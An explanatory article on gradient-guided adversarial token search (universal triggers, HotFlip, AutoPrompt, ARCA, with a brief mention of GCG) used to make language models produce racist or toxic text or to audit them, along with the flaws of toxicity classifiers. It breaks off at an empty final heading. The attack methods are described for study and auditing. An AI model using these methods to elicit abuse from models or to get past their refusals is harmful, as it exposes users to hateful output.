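# Universal adversarial triggers and gradient-guided token search for eliciting toxic text

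## Language models, toxic text and searched inputs

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of words or word fragments that steers a language model toward one chosen kind of output, regardless of the surrounding text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and used a computer search to find such strings, including one that made the language model GPT-2 write racist text after harmless input. These strings often look like gibberish, and researchers disagree about how useful they are. Some want to train safer models on them, others hope to learn from them what a model has picked up from its training text, and others think they show only that models fail easily on input nobody sends.

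### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) studied a model with a vocabulary of 32,000, and 50,000 is also a common size. A neural network computes with numbers, so the model represents each token with an embedding, which is a list of, for example, 1,024 numbers. The embeddings form a table with one row per token, and the network receives only the rows for the tokens in the input.

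A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers correct for length with perplexity. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) defines perplexity as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text of N tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is then the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Gibberish has high perplexity because the model gives its tokens low probabilities. For example, probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10,000 and 1/100,000 give a perplexity of 10,000.

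Generating text requires a rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after removing the least likely tokens. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) describes two common ways to remove them. If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches 0.9, here the first three, and rescales them to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158.

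The rule matters when someone says that an input "makes" a model offensive. Under sampling, the same input gives different outputs, so the claim needs a count of how many are offensive. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took beginnings of sentences from web pages and had GPT-2 continue each one 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of toxic beginnings and 48% of innocuous ones. A prompt needs only a 2.6% chance of a toxic continuation per draw to reach 48% over 25 draws. These results matter when interpreting a searched string's high success rate, because ordinary text also brings out some toxicity and repeated draws can make a rare event look common.

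### Training toward a text and away from it

Ordinary likelihood training uses real text to adjust a model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next. Training minimizes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.61 at p = 0.01, so it is largest where the model gave the real next token the least probability.

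This loss does not specify what the model should avoid. A trainer can specify that with training negatives, which are examples of unwanted output that training should make less likely. Welleck and colleagues proposed the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives an unwanted token. The loss rises with p, from about 0.01 at p = 0.01 to 0.69 at p = 0.5. They multiply this penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss, so that the model keeps learning from good text while it unlearns the bad. They were trying to reduce dull text. With greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in their model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text, and their negatives were mostly tokens that had already appeared. The same formula applies to insults, and a trainer can penalize a whole unwanted text by summing the penalty over its tokens.

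The formula implies that the gradient of the unlikelihood loss with respect to a token's logit, the raw score from which its probability is computed, equals p. The gradient is therefore fifty times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. An insult that the model would almost never produce in a given context is nearly useless as a negative example there, however vile it is. Effective training requires inputs after which the model gives the insult a high probability, and finding them is a search problem.

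### What a gradient says about an input

Training uses a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The same calculation can extend back to the input embeddings while the weights stay frozen. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, not just its replies.

Let the loss be −log p for some offensive output, so that a lower loss makes the output more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−2, 1). The loss then falls at a rate of 2 as the first number increases, and rises at a rate of 1 as the second does. If we swap in a token at (1.5, 0.5), the predicted change in loss is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the swap looks promising.

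If an input could be any list of numbers, the search would be easy, because one could repeatedly take a small step against the gradient and recompute it. Researchers do this and call the result a soft prompt, but a soft prompt is not text. A small step from one token's embedding lands at a point between tokens that matches none of them, which is what *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) means by calling tokens "not directly differentiable". Rounding the finished soft prompt to the nearest real tokens strongly degrades performance, according to *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which draws on earlier experiments. The paper also notes that rounding after every step can stall the search, because the embedding can return to where it started if neighboring tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned.

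Trying every possible string is also infeasible. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 50,000⁶ strings, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need roughly 500 billion years. Even finding the single swap that most improves a given six-token string would mean testing about 300,000 candidates, each with its own run of the model.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by changing single characters, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap and rank them all after one forward and one backward pass through the model. The estimate is linear, so it is reliable only close to the current token, and other tokens are seldom close. A gradient-guided token search therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on the shortlist to see which of them work.

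### Deciding what is toxic

A search for toxic output also needs a way to detect toxicity. For about a decade that was usually Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It is a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely people are to judge a text offensive and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its makers trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites. Gehman and colleagues count a prompt as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

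Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. This matters because if a score of 0.5 means even odds in that collection, then by Bayes' rule it means odds of 1 to 19 in a collection where 5% of the texts are toxic. The score also does not measure severity. A score of 0.9 signals more confidence than 0.6 that a text is toxic, but not necessarily a worse insult.

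The classifier also makes systematic errors. Hartmann and colleagues review findings that it overestimates the toxicity of text that merely names an identity ("I am a gay man"), reclaimed slurs and African-American English, while it misses hate that relies on background knowledge. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. After Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection reduced the number of prompts labeled toxic by 49%.

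The classifier is even less reliable on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues checked small samples by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88% of human texts but only 80% of GPT-2's. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the output of strongly detoxified models, and most of the texts that the classifier still scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Anyone who runs an automatic search against a classifier should expect the results to include the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's real insults, because the search keeps whatever scores highest.

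Perspective API's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and large language models are replacing it. Their labels agree fairly well with human ones. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility toward AI online, GPT-5.4-mini reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 with human toxicity labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that GPT-5-mini matched human hate-speech labels in 86.4% of cases, and that most of its errors were harmless text labeled as hateful.

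Good average agreement with human raters can hide a systematic error, though. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven language models on news comments and found that all of them mistake the word "you" for aggression. Among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Yue did not find the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, where it could have been a serious problem for research because chatbots' insults tend to address the user.

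All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, but the human raters disagree among themselves. Welbl and colleagues' raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is related to raters' beliefs rather than carelessness. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher someone scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). More conservative raters were more likely to find African-American English offensive. A label of "toxic" therefore records what some group of raters thought, and a success rate built on such labels is less precise than its decimal places suggest. This matters most for borderline text that a classifier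 scores near its threshold, and least for blatant slurs and threats.

### Where offensive test inputs come from

Developers who want to know when a language model produces offensive text need inputs to test it with. People can write inputs that a user might really send, but this is slow, costly and limited to what the writers think of. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that another language model can write fluent questions in huge numbers. A token search can also build inputs by keeping the tokens that raise the probability of the unwanted output, whether or not the result reads as language.

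The last method is attractive for collecting training negatives because it searches directly for inputs that make the unwanted output likely. Its weakness is that users will hardly ever type the resulting strings by accident. Perez and colleagues set aside the "nonsensical character sequences" from gradient-based search because they wanted test inputs in well-formed language, since those represent the failures that users may meet. If a model answers a nonsensical sequence with racist abuse, the abuse is real, but a computer had to construct the situation.

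## How gradient-guided search finds a trigger

Most attacks on text models alter one input at a time. Wallace and colleagues looked for a single string that would work when joined to any input. They considered this a greater threat because someone with white-box access can compute the string once and share it with people who have neither access nor skill. They also expected to learn more from it, since a string that works on every input must exploit some general pattern in the model.

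### One string for many inputs

A search needs a score to compare triggers, and the demand that a trigger work everywhere is part of that score. For a text classifier, the search minimizes an expected loss over many inputs:

E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here t is the trigger, x is an input from a collection such as film reviews, and f(t; x) is the model's prediction for the two joined together. The attacker wants the model to predict the label ỹ, and L is the model's loss with ỹ treated as the correct label. E is the expected value, in practice an average over a batch of inputs. Suppose one trigger gives losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0 on three reviews, and another gives 1.0 on each. The first brings the prediction closer to ỹ on two reviews, but its average loss is 1.4, so the attacker prefers the second.

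Text generation has no label to aim for. A trigger also cannot force one exact sentence after every input, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote. Wallace and colleagues therefore gathered a set of target texts with the kind of content they wanted and searched for a trigger that makes such texts more likely in general. The loss for one target text is

Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th word of the target after reading the trigger, the user's input and the target's earlier words. The search averages this sum over targets and inputs. Since log(1 − p) falls from 0 toward minus infinity as p rises from 0 to 1, minimizing the sum pushes the probabilities up.

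This loss is the unlikelihood loss with its sign reversed, and the search uses it to change the input instead of the weights. Like the original, it produces almost no gradient for low-probability words, so the search gets most of its guidance from target words that already have a moderate probability. AutoPrompt and other later methods instead use the ordinary loss, −log p, whose gradient with respect to a word's logit is −(1 − p), which is strongest for the least likely words.

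Wallace and colleagues first took their targets from racist tweets and their inputs from non-racist ones. They later found that they got similar results with thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, averaging about ten words each, and no user inputs. This made the search much simpler, but the score was no longer averaged over inputs, so it didn't measure whether the trigger works in front of other text. Someone also has to write the targets in advance, which a later method, ARCA, avoids by searching for the prompt and the output together.

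### Estimating every swap at once

The search uses HotFlip's linear estimate to guess which token swaps would improve the score. Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the estimate for characters. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per letter of the alphabet, with 1 for the current letter and 0 for all others. Replacing *a* with *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. HotFlip treats the loss as a linear function of these entries, so it estimates the change in loss as the gradient for *b*'s entry minus the gradient for *a*'s. One backward pass computes all of these gradients.

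Tokens work the same way. Looking up a token's row in the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out. The gradient at a token's one-hot entry is therefore the dot product of that token's embedding with the gradient at the input embedding. Subtracting the value for the current token gives the formula that Wallace and colleagues use:

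predicted change in loss = (e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the embedding of the current trigger token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e, averaged over the batch. Ranking a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for one position requires 50,000 dot products, which together take less computation than one run of the model.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the estimate on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. To change several characters, they recomputed the gradient after each change and added up the estimates. The attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. People could still read the altered stories. Their median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

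Because the estimate takes so little computation, the researchers could also generate altered stories throughout training and have the classifier learn from them. This cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the error rate on unaltered stories fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random character changes instead only lowered the attack's success rate to 95.6%. Ebrahimi and colleagues think most attacks still succeeded after training on the searched examples mainly because the final test used a more thorough search than was practical during training.

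### Why the shortlist needs a test

To work out one step of the search by hand, suppose again that embeddings have only two numbers. The current trigger token is at (1, 0), the averaged gradient there is (0.4, −0.6), and the loss is 5.0. For a candidate at (0, 1), the predicted change in loss is (0 − 1) × 0.4 + (1 − 0) × (−0.6) = −1.0. The same calculation gives −0.5 for a candidate at (0.5, 0.5) and +1.0 for one at (2, −1). A search with a shortlist of two drops the third candidate and runs the model on the other two. The exact losses below are invented for the example.

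| Candidate | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| (2, −1) | +1.0 | 6.0 | not tested |

The test reverses the order of the two shortlisted candidates, and the search keeps (0.5, 0.5). Both lie in the same direction from the current token, but (0, 1) is twice as far away. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps falling at its initial rate over the whole distance. Here the loss falls more slowly along the way and starts to rise before (0, 1), a change that the gradient at the current token cannot show.

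According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), the estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the current input and that everything else in the input stays fixed. The survey says that "in most cases probably neither assumption holds", yet the search usually succeeds anyway. The exact test helps explain why, because the gradient only has to get a good token onto the shortlist, not rank it first. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier with five-word triggers, testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results.

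The test covers only shortlisted tokens, so it misses good tokens that the gradient ranked too low. Cardoso and colleagues, who search for inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, therefore use the gradient for only about half of their swaps. They draw the other replacements from the model's own next-token predictions.

### The complete search

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues began with six copies of the token "a". The algorithm computes the averaged gradient at each of the six positions and shortlists 100 replacements per position. Working from left to right, it tests the 100 candidates for the first position, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and moves to the second position with the new first token in place. One pass over the trigger takes 600 tests, compared with about 300,000 for trying every token at every position. The algorithm then computes new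 gradients for the revised trigger and starts another pass. Sheng, Chang and colleagues, who adapted the algorithm in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), write that the search ends when no replacement improves the score.

Keeping only the best candidate at each position is greedy, and an early choice can rule out a better combination later. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several versions of the trigger at each step. With a beam size of 5 and 20 candidates, each position produces up to 100 versions, and the search keeps the best five. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search substantially improved their attacks on reading-comprehension models but had little or no effect on attacks on classifiers. Because their computing power was limited, they used a beam size of 1 for GPT-2, which is a greedy search.

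When the search places two subword tokens side by side, the language model's tokenizer may split the combined text differently. For example, it might turn "go" followed by "at" into the single token "goat". The algorithm therefore converts the trigger back to text after each replacement and tokenizes it again. With triggers of three to six tokens, this rarely affected the search.

The starting tokens also made little difference. Wallace and colleagues tried the token closest to the average of all embeddings and several random starts. The final losses were similar, so they concluded that many effective triggers exist. This is a reason for caution when interpreting a trigger's words, since another run could have produced different words that work about as well. Cardoso and colleagues found the opposite when they used a later relative of this search to activate single features. Their starting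 prompt strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts that they optimized in parallel often ended with very different losses. Racist text in general is a much broader target than one internal feature, which may explain the difference.

### What the search found

The clearest harmless example is an attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would make it label positive reviews as negative. They excluded words that express an opinion, because adding an insult to a review would prove little. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them. In the other direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more, with accuracy on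 positive reviews at 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

The search on GPT-2 used the smallest public version, with 117 million parameters. It found a six-token trigger, a jumble of word fragments, some in capitals, that ends with the name of a racial group. Wallace and colleagues prompted the model with this trigger and generated 100 continuations, sampling each token from the ten most likely. They labeled the continuations by hand and judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to be explicitly racist. Each continuation was counted separately, so repeated sampling does not inflate these percentages.

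The trigger's effect depends heavily on the tokens other than the group's name. When Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 the name alone, only 2% of 100 continuations were explicitly racist. The output was still egregious when they kept the rest of the trigger and substituted another group's name. The name seems mainly to determine whom the abuse is about.

The exact percentages deserve less trust. Wallace and colleagues sorted each continuation into one of four categories and reported 63% racist, 20% racial but not offensive, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% neither. These add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. The researchers also labeled the continuations themselves, and they call such judgments highly subjective. But the conclusion would hold even if the racist share were 53% instead of 63%, because it was only 2% when the prompt was the group's name alone.

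A more important limitation is that the GPT-2 count doesn't test whether the trigger works across user inputs, as "universal" implies. All 100 continuations followed the trigger alone, and the simplified search also left out user inputs. Wallace and colleagues do show racist continuations after harmless inputs such as "my mother", but these are single examples without a success rate. Their film-review result is better evidence of universality because they measured the effect over a whole test set. They also found that the GPT-2 trigger produces racist text from a GPT-2 model about three times as large.

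### AutoPrompt: the same search as a test of knowledge

Only the loss function in this algorithm is specific to the task, so the same search can also find prompts that elicit correct answers. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) used it to test what BERT and RoBERTa know. Both are masked language models, trained to fill in blanks in text. A researcher can test whether such a model knows a fact by giving it a sentence with a blank, but a low score may only mean that the sentence was badly worded. Researchers also commonly train a small classifier on the model's internal states, but the classifier may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy doesn't show what the model knows. AutoPrompt searches for better wording without changing the model's weights.

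The method places each input in a template. For film reviews, the template is the review, followed by a few trigger tokens that are the same for every review, and then a blank for the model to fill. Some words count as positive, such as "marvelous", and others as negative, such as "worse". The model's probability for a label is the sum of its probabilities for that label's words in the blank. Shin and colleagues also automated the choice of these words. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the blank, then picked the words that the classifier associated most strongly with each label.

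AutoPrompt reuses the gradient ranking, the shortlist and the exact test, but it starts from blanks instead of repeated words and maximizes the probability of the correct label. It draws the shortlist from one batch of examples and tests it on another, which helps avoid tokens that happen to suit only the first batch. After each round, it scores the current prompt on held-out examples, and it returns the best prompt from the whole search.

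The best template for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. In a test of facts about people, places and things, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with prompts found by search, 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. Nonsensical wording can therefore elicit correct answers as well as abuse. Trigger length made little difference here, whereas longer triggers had clearly harmed the film-review classifier more.

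Shin and colleagues regard such scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains, since a better prompt might elicit more. But the scores could also overstate that knowledge, because the search learns from up to 1,000 labeled facts per type of relation and can build some of the answers into the prompt. To limit this, the researchers barred proper nouns and any answer from the training facts from the trigger tokens. They still found that when one label was much more common than the others, the prompts often just made that label more likely. They also call the method "sometimes brittle", which they attribute to the greedy search.

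In another experiment, they tested whether BERT was remembering facts or reading them. They gave it a sentence stating a fact, followed by a searched prompt asking for that fact, and BERT answered correctly 90.7% of the time. They then made the sentences false, for example by changing a Japanese actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and ran the search again. Accuracy fell to 56.4%. Much of the original score had therefore come from what BERT remembered, which supports the view that the prompts draw on knowledge in the model.

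The prompts are hard to interpret. The one for an athlete's position on a team reads "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but clearly about sport. A RoBERTa prompt for the instrument a musician plays contains the word "Trump".

A later, related method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), targets chat models, which usually refuse harmful requests. It adds a string to the request and searches for tokens in that string that make a compliant reply more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of methods for provoking harmful replies, describes GCG as a combination of greedy and gradient-based search and says that AutoPrompt selects candidates differently.

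### Triggers that make text less biased

The search can also push a model away from offensive text. Sheng and colleagues studied pairs of social groups and measured "regard", meaning whether a text makes people think better or worse of the group it mentions. Their target texts were 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive descriptions of people. Let F(r, d) be the total log-probability of the targets with regard r when they follow the trigger and a prompt that mentions group d, such as "The woman was described as". To bias the model against group A and in favor of group B, the search maximizes

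F(negative, A) + F(positive, B) − F(positive, A) − F(negative, B)

To reduce bias, it maximizes the neutral and positive terms for both groups and subtracts the negative terms for both:

F(neutral, A) + F(positive, A) + F(neutral, B) + F(positive, B) − F(negative, A) − F(negative, B)

The second score has no term for the difference between the groups. If the difference shrinks, it is because the model writes less negative text about both groups.

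Sheng and colleagues ran the search on the small GPT-2 for three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people. They used a classifier to label 1,000 texts per group and condition. The first kind of trigger could strengthen or reverse the model's existing bias, and the second kind narrowed the gap for every pair. Making the model negative about white people was harder than making it negative about Black people, which the researchers suspect is partly due to its existing bias. Although the triggers are nonsense, human raters scored the grammar of the text that follows them between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5, about the same as without a trigger.

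They then tried the method on DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2, with questions such as what a person with a given first name was known for. Without a trigger, the average regard of the replies was 0.30 for names common among Black Americans and 0.37 for names common among white Americans. With a trigger hidden in front of the question, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.52. The search had used 16 of the names. For 24 others, the improvement was nearly the same, from 0.31 and 0.39 to 0.53 and 0.51. This result directly tests whether a trigger works on inputs outside the search, although the questions all had a similar form. The GPT-2 experiment with racist text had no such test.

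The classifier that produced these scores was right about 80% of the time on its test data, so the researchers also had people rate part of the output. For GPT-2, average human and automatic scores correlated at 0.69. The general direction of the results is therefore credible, but a remaining gap of 0.01 between groups is too small to mean much.

It is unclear whether bias-reducing triggers make a model fairer in any deeper sense, because they also change the topic of its output. One such trigger for GPT-2 contained a camera brand and the name of a conservation group, and the model wrote about photography and nature. The trigger for DialoGPT was "MITkjRole Advent agile pace". When asked what Shanice was known for, the chatbot suggested fighting people, but after the trigger was added it replied that she was a professor at MIT. Both answers were made up, since the question gave only a first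 name, and the mention of MIT appears to come from the trigger's first three letters.

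## Searching for prompts and outputs together

Trigger search and AutoPrompt both need a list of target outputs, but a developer who wants to know what a model might write about a public figure can't list every possible insult in advance. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) let the search choose the output along with the prompt. They present this as a way to audit a model for failures before release.

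### The auditing objective

An audit begins with an auditing objective φ(x, o), a score for how well a prompt x and an output o match the behavior the auditor is looking for. To find insults about a celebrity, Jones and colleagues add scores for the prompt starting with the celebrity's name, the prompt being harmless and the output being toxic. To find prompts that make a model switch from French to English, they add a score for French in the prompt to one for English in the output. If the auditor is looking for an exact output, φ is 1 for that output and 0 for all others.

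Any harmless sentence paired with any insult would get a high score, so the model must also actually write the output. Jones and colleagues require o to be the greedy completion of x. If f(x) is that completion, the problem is to

maximize φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

Greedy decoding always gives the same text for a given prompt, so one run is enough to confirm a prompt-output pair. But the pair doesn't show how often users would see that output under sampling, where even the most probable token may come up only one time in ten.

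The condition f(x) = o is hard to search with. A prompt that nearly produces the output fails just as completely as one that comes nowhere close, and picking the most probable token gives no usable gradient. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a term that rises gradually as the output becomes more likely:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

Here p(o | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole output after the prompt, and λ is a chosen weight. If p(o | x) exceeds 0.5, then o must be the greedy completion. The probability of the output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and none of these can exceed 1, so each must be above 0.5, which makes each token the most probable one at its step. Smaller values often suffice. If an output's two tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the product is 0.12, but o is still the greedy completion as long as no other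 token is more probable at either step. The search checks the original condition as it goes, and stops when f(x) = o and φ is high enough, or when it runs out of attempts.

Since each prompt has only one greedy completion, one could also search over prompts alone and score their completions, but the output would then change only through changes to the prompt. A joint search can put an insult directly into the output and then look for a prompt that leads to it. Jones and colleagues consider this especially useful for rare behavior.

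### Why the last output token has no gradient

Jones and colleagues' algorithm, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), starts from random tokens in both the prompt and the output. It then goes through the positions one by one, replacing the token at each while holding the others fixed. Like the earlier searches, it ranks the whole vocabulary with a fast estimate and runs the model only on the best candidates, of which ARCA keeps 32. However, the estimate used in the earlier searches fails when the token being replaced is in the output.

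An output of two tokens, o₁ and o₂, is enough to show the problem. Its log-probability has two terms:

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁)

Suppose ARCA is replacing o₂. The model takes the prompt and o₁ as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. The choice of o₂ only determines which of these probabilities is used. Because o₂ is never an input, a small change to its input embedding has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a ranking based on it would give every token the same score. No gradient is needed, though, because one run of the model gives the exact log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. For example, candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.001 have log-probabilities of −0.51, −1.20 and −6.91.

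Replacing o₁ affects both terms. The first is again exact, because one run on the prompt gives the probability of every candidate. The second depends on how likely o₂ is after the new token, and computing it exactly would take a separate run for each candidate. Because the model reads the new token before predicting o₂, a gradient can estimate this term. Suppose candidate A has an exact first term of −1 and an estimated second term of −3, while candidate B has −7 and −1. The sums are −4 and −8, so A ranks higher. The gradient alone would have favored B, which the model hardly ever writes after this prompt.

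The same split works for outputs of any length. By the chain rule of probability, putting a token v at position i of an output with n tokens gives

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

ARCA computes the first part, the autoregressive term, exactly, and estimates the second part, together with φ, by a linear approximation. When it replaces a prompt token, there is no autoregressive term, so it ranks candidates using only the linear approximation.

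### Averaging gradients at random tokens

ARCA also changes where the search takes its gradients. HotFlip and its successors use the gradient at the current token, which is a poor guide to distant candidates. ARCA puts k random tokens v₁, …, vₖ in the position, computes a gradient at each, and averages the resulting estimates. If g is the part of the score that needs estimating and eᵥ is the embedding of candidate v, the ranking uses

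(1/k) Σ eᵥ · ∇g(vⱼ)

The full linear approximation has other terms, but they are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens and computed their gradients in a single batch. They suspect that averaging helps because it reduces noise and describes the score over the whole range of tokens instead of around one point.

The ARCA paper compares the method with two others on the same objective. AutoPrompt uses a single linear approximation of the whole objective, taken at the current token, so it has no information about the last output token. GBDA, an attack from 2021, keeps a probability for each vocabulary token at every position and adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps instead of swapping tokens. It uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces each random draw with a smooth mixture of tokens so that a gradient can be computed.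 At the end, it takes the most probable token at each position. As with rounding a soft prompt, these tokens may score poorly even if the mixture scored well.

### Recovering known toxic comments

The first experiment fixed the output and searched only for a prompt. Jones and colleagues tested GPT-2 large, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They took targets from CivilComments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity labels, and kept short comments that at least half of the raters had found toxic. This gave 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. Each method had five attempts per target at each prompt length from two to eight tokens. The prompt could not share tokens with the target, since the model might otherwise repeat them.

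ARCA almost always did best on both models, and its lead was largest on longer targets. Since the output was fixed, the autoregressive term had no effect, so ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt came entirely from averaging gradients. ARCA took between 2 and 12 seconds on average to find a correct prompt, depending on the target's length, while GBDA took about 20.

All three methods failed more often than they succeeded on three-token targets. Some of these targets may be impossible to elicit, because no prompt of the allowed length makes them the greedy completion. Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only targets that some method elicited at least once. For three-token targets on GPT-2, it was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. This rate is a fair way to compare the methods, but it is a poor measure of how many dangerous prompts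 they miss, because it excludes targets that have a solution no attempt found, along with the impossible ones.

The success rate also doesn't measure how often GPT-2 misbehaves. One pair ARCA found is "guinea" followed by "pig", which is an insult on its own but here just completes the animal's name. In another pair, a prompt containing a nationality and the word "functionally" leads to "illiterate". This may reflect prejudice or just the common phrase "functionally illiterate", and one would have to try other nationalities to know whether this one matters.

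A second test with fixed outputs used the names of the 100 US senators. For GPT-2, ARCA found a prompt in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%. When prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, which excludes many lists of names and titles, ARCA succeeded in 55% and AutoPrompt in 30%. GBDA never succeeded in more than 5% of attempts. These prompts led GPT-2 to make errors that a person can check, such as completing "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had left that office.

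### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

Recovering a toxic comment is less worrying if the prompt was already abusive. Most of ten randomly chosen prompts that ARCA found for GPT-2 contain an insult or an obscenity themselves. In their next experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore asked for a harmless prompt with a toxic output and left both to the search. If t(v) is the probability that token v is toxic, the auditing objective is

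φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − t(xᵢ)) + Σ log t(oᵢ)

The first sum runs over the prompt and the second over the output. A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had toxicity below 0.01, at least one output token had toxicity above 0.5, and the output was the greedy completion.

ARCA found such pairs for every combination of prompt and output length on both models, while AutoPrompt found none. AutoPrompt doesn't account for which output tokens are likely after the earlier ones, so it has trouble building an output that the model would generate. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that the autoregressive term helps, because the two methods had performed much more similarly when the output was fixed. In a similar search for French or German prompts with English completions, ARCA found some pairs, though less often than in the toxicity experiment, and AutoPrompt again found none.

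### How the search exploits its own score

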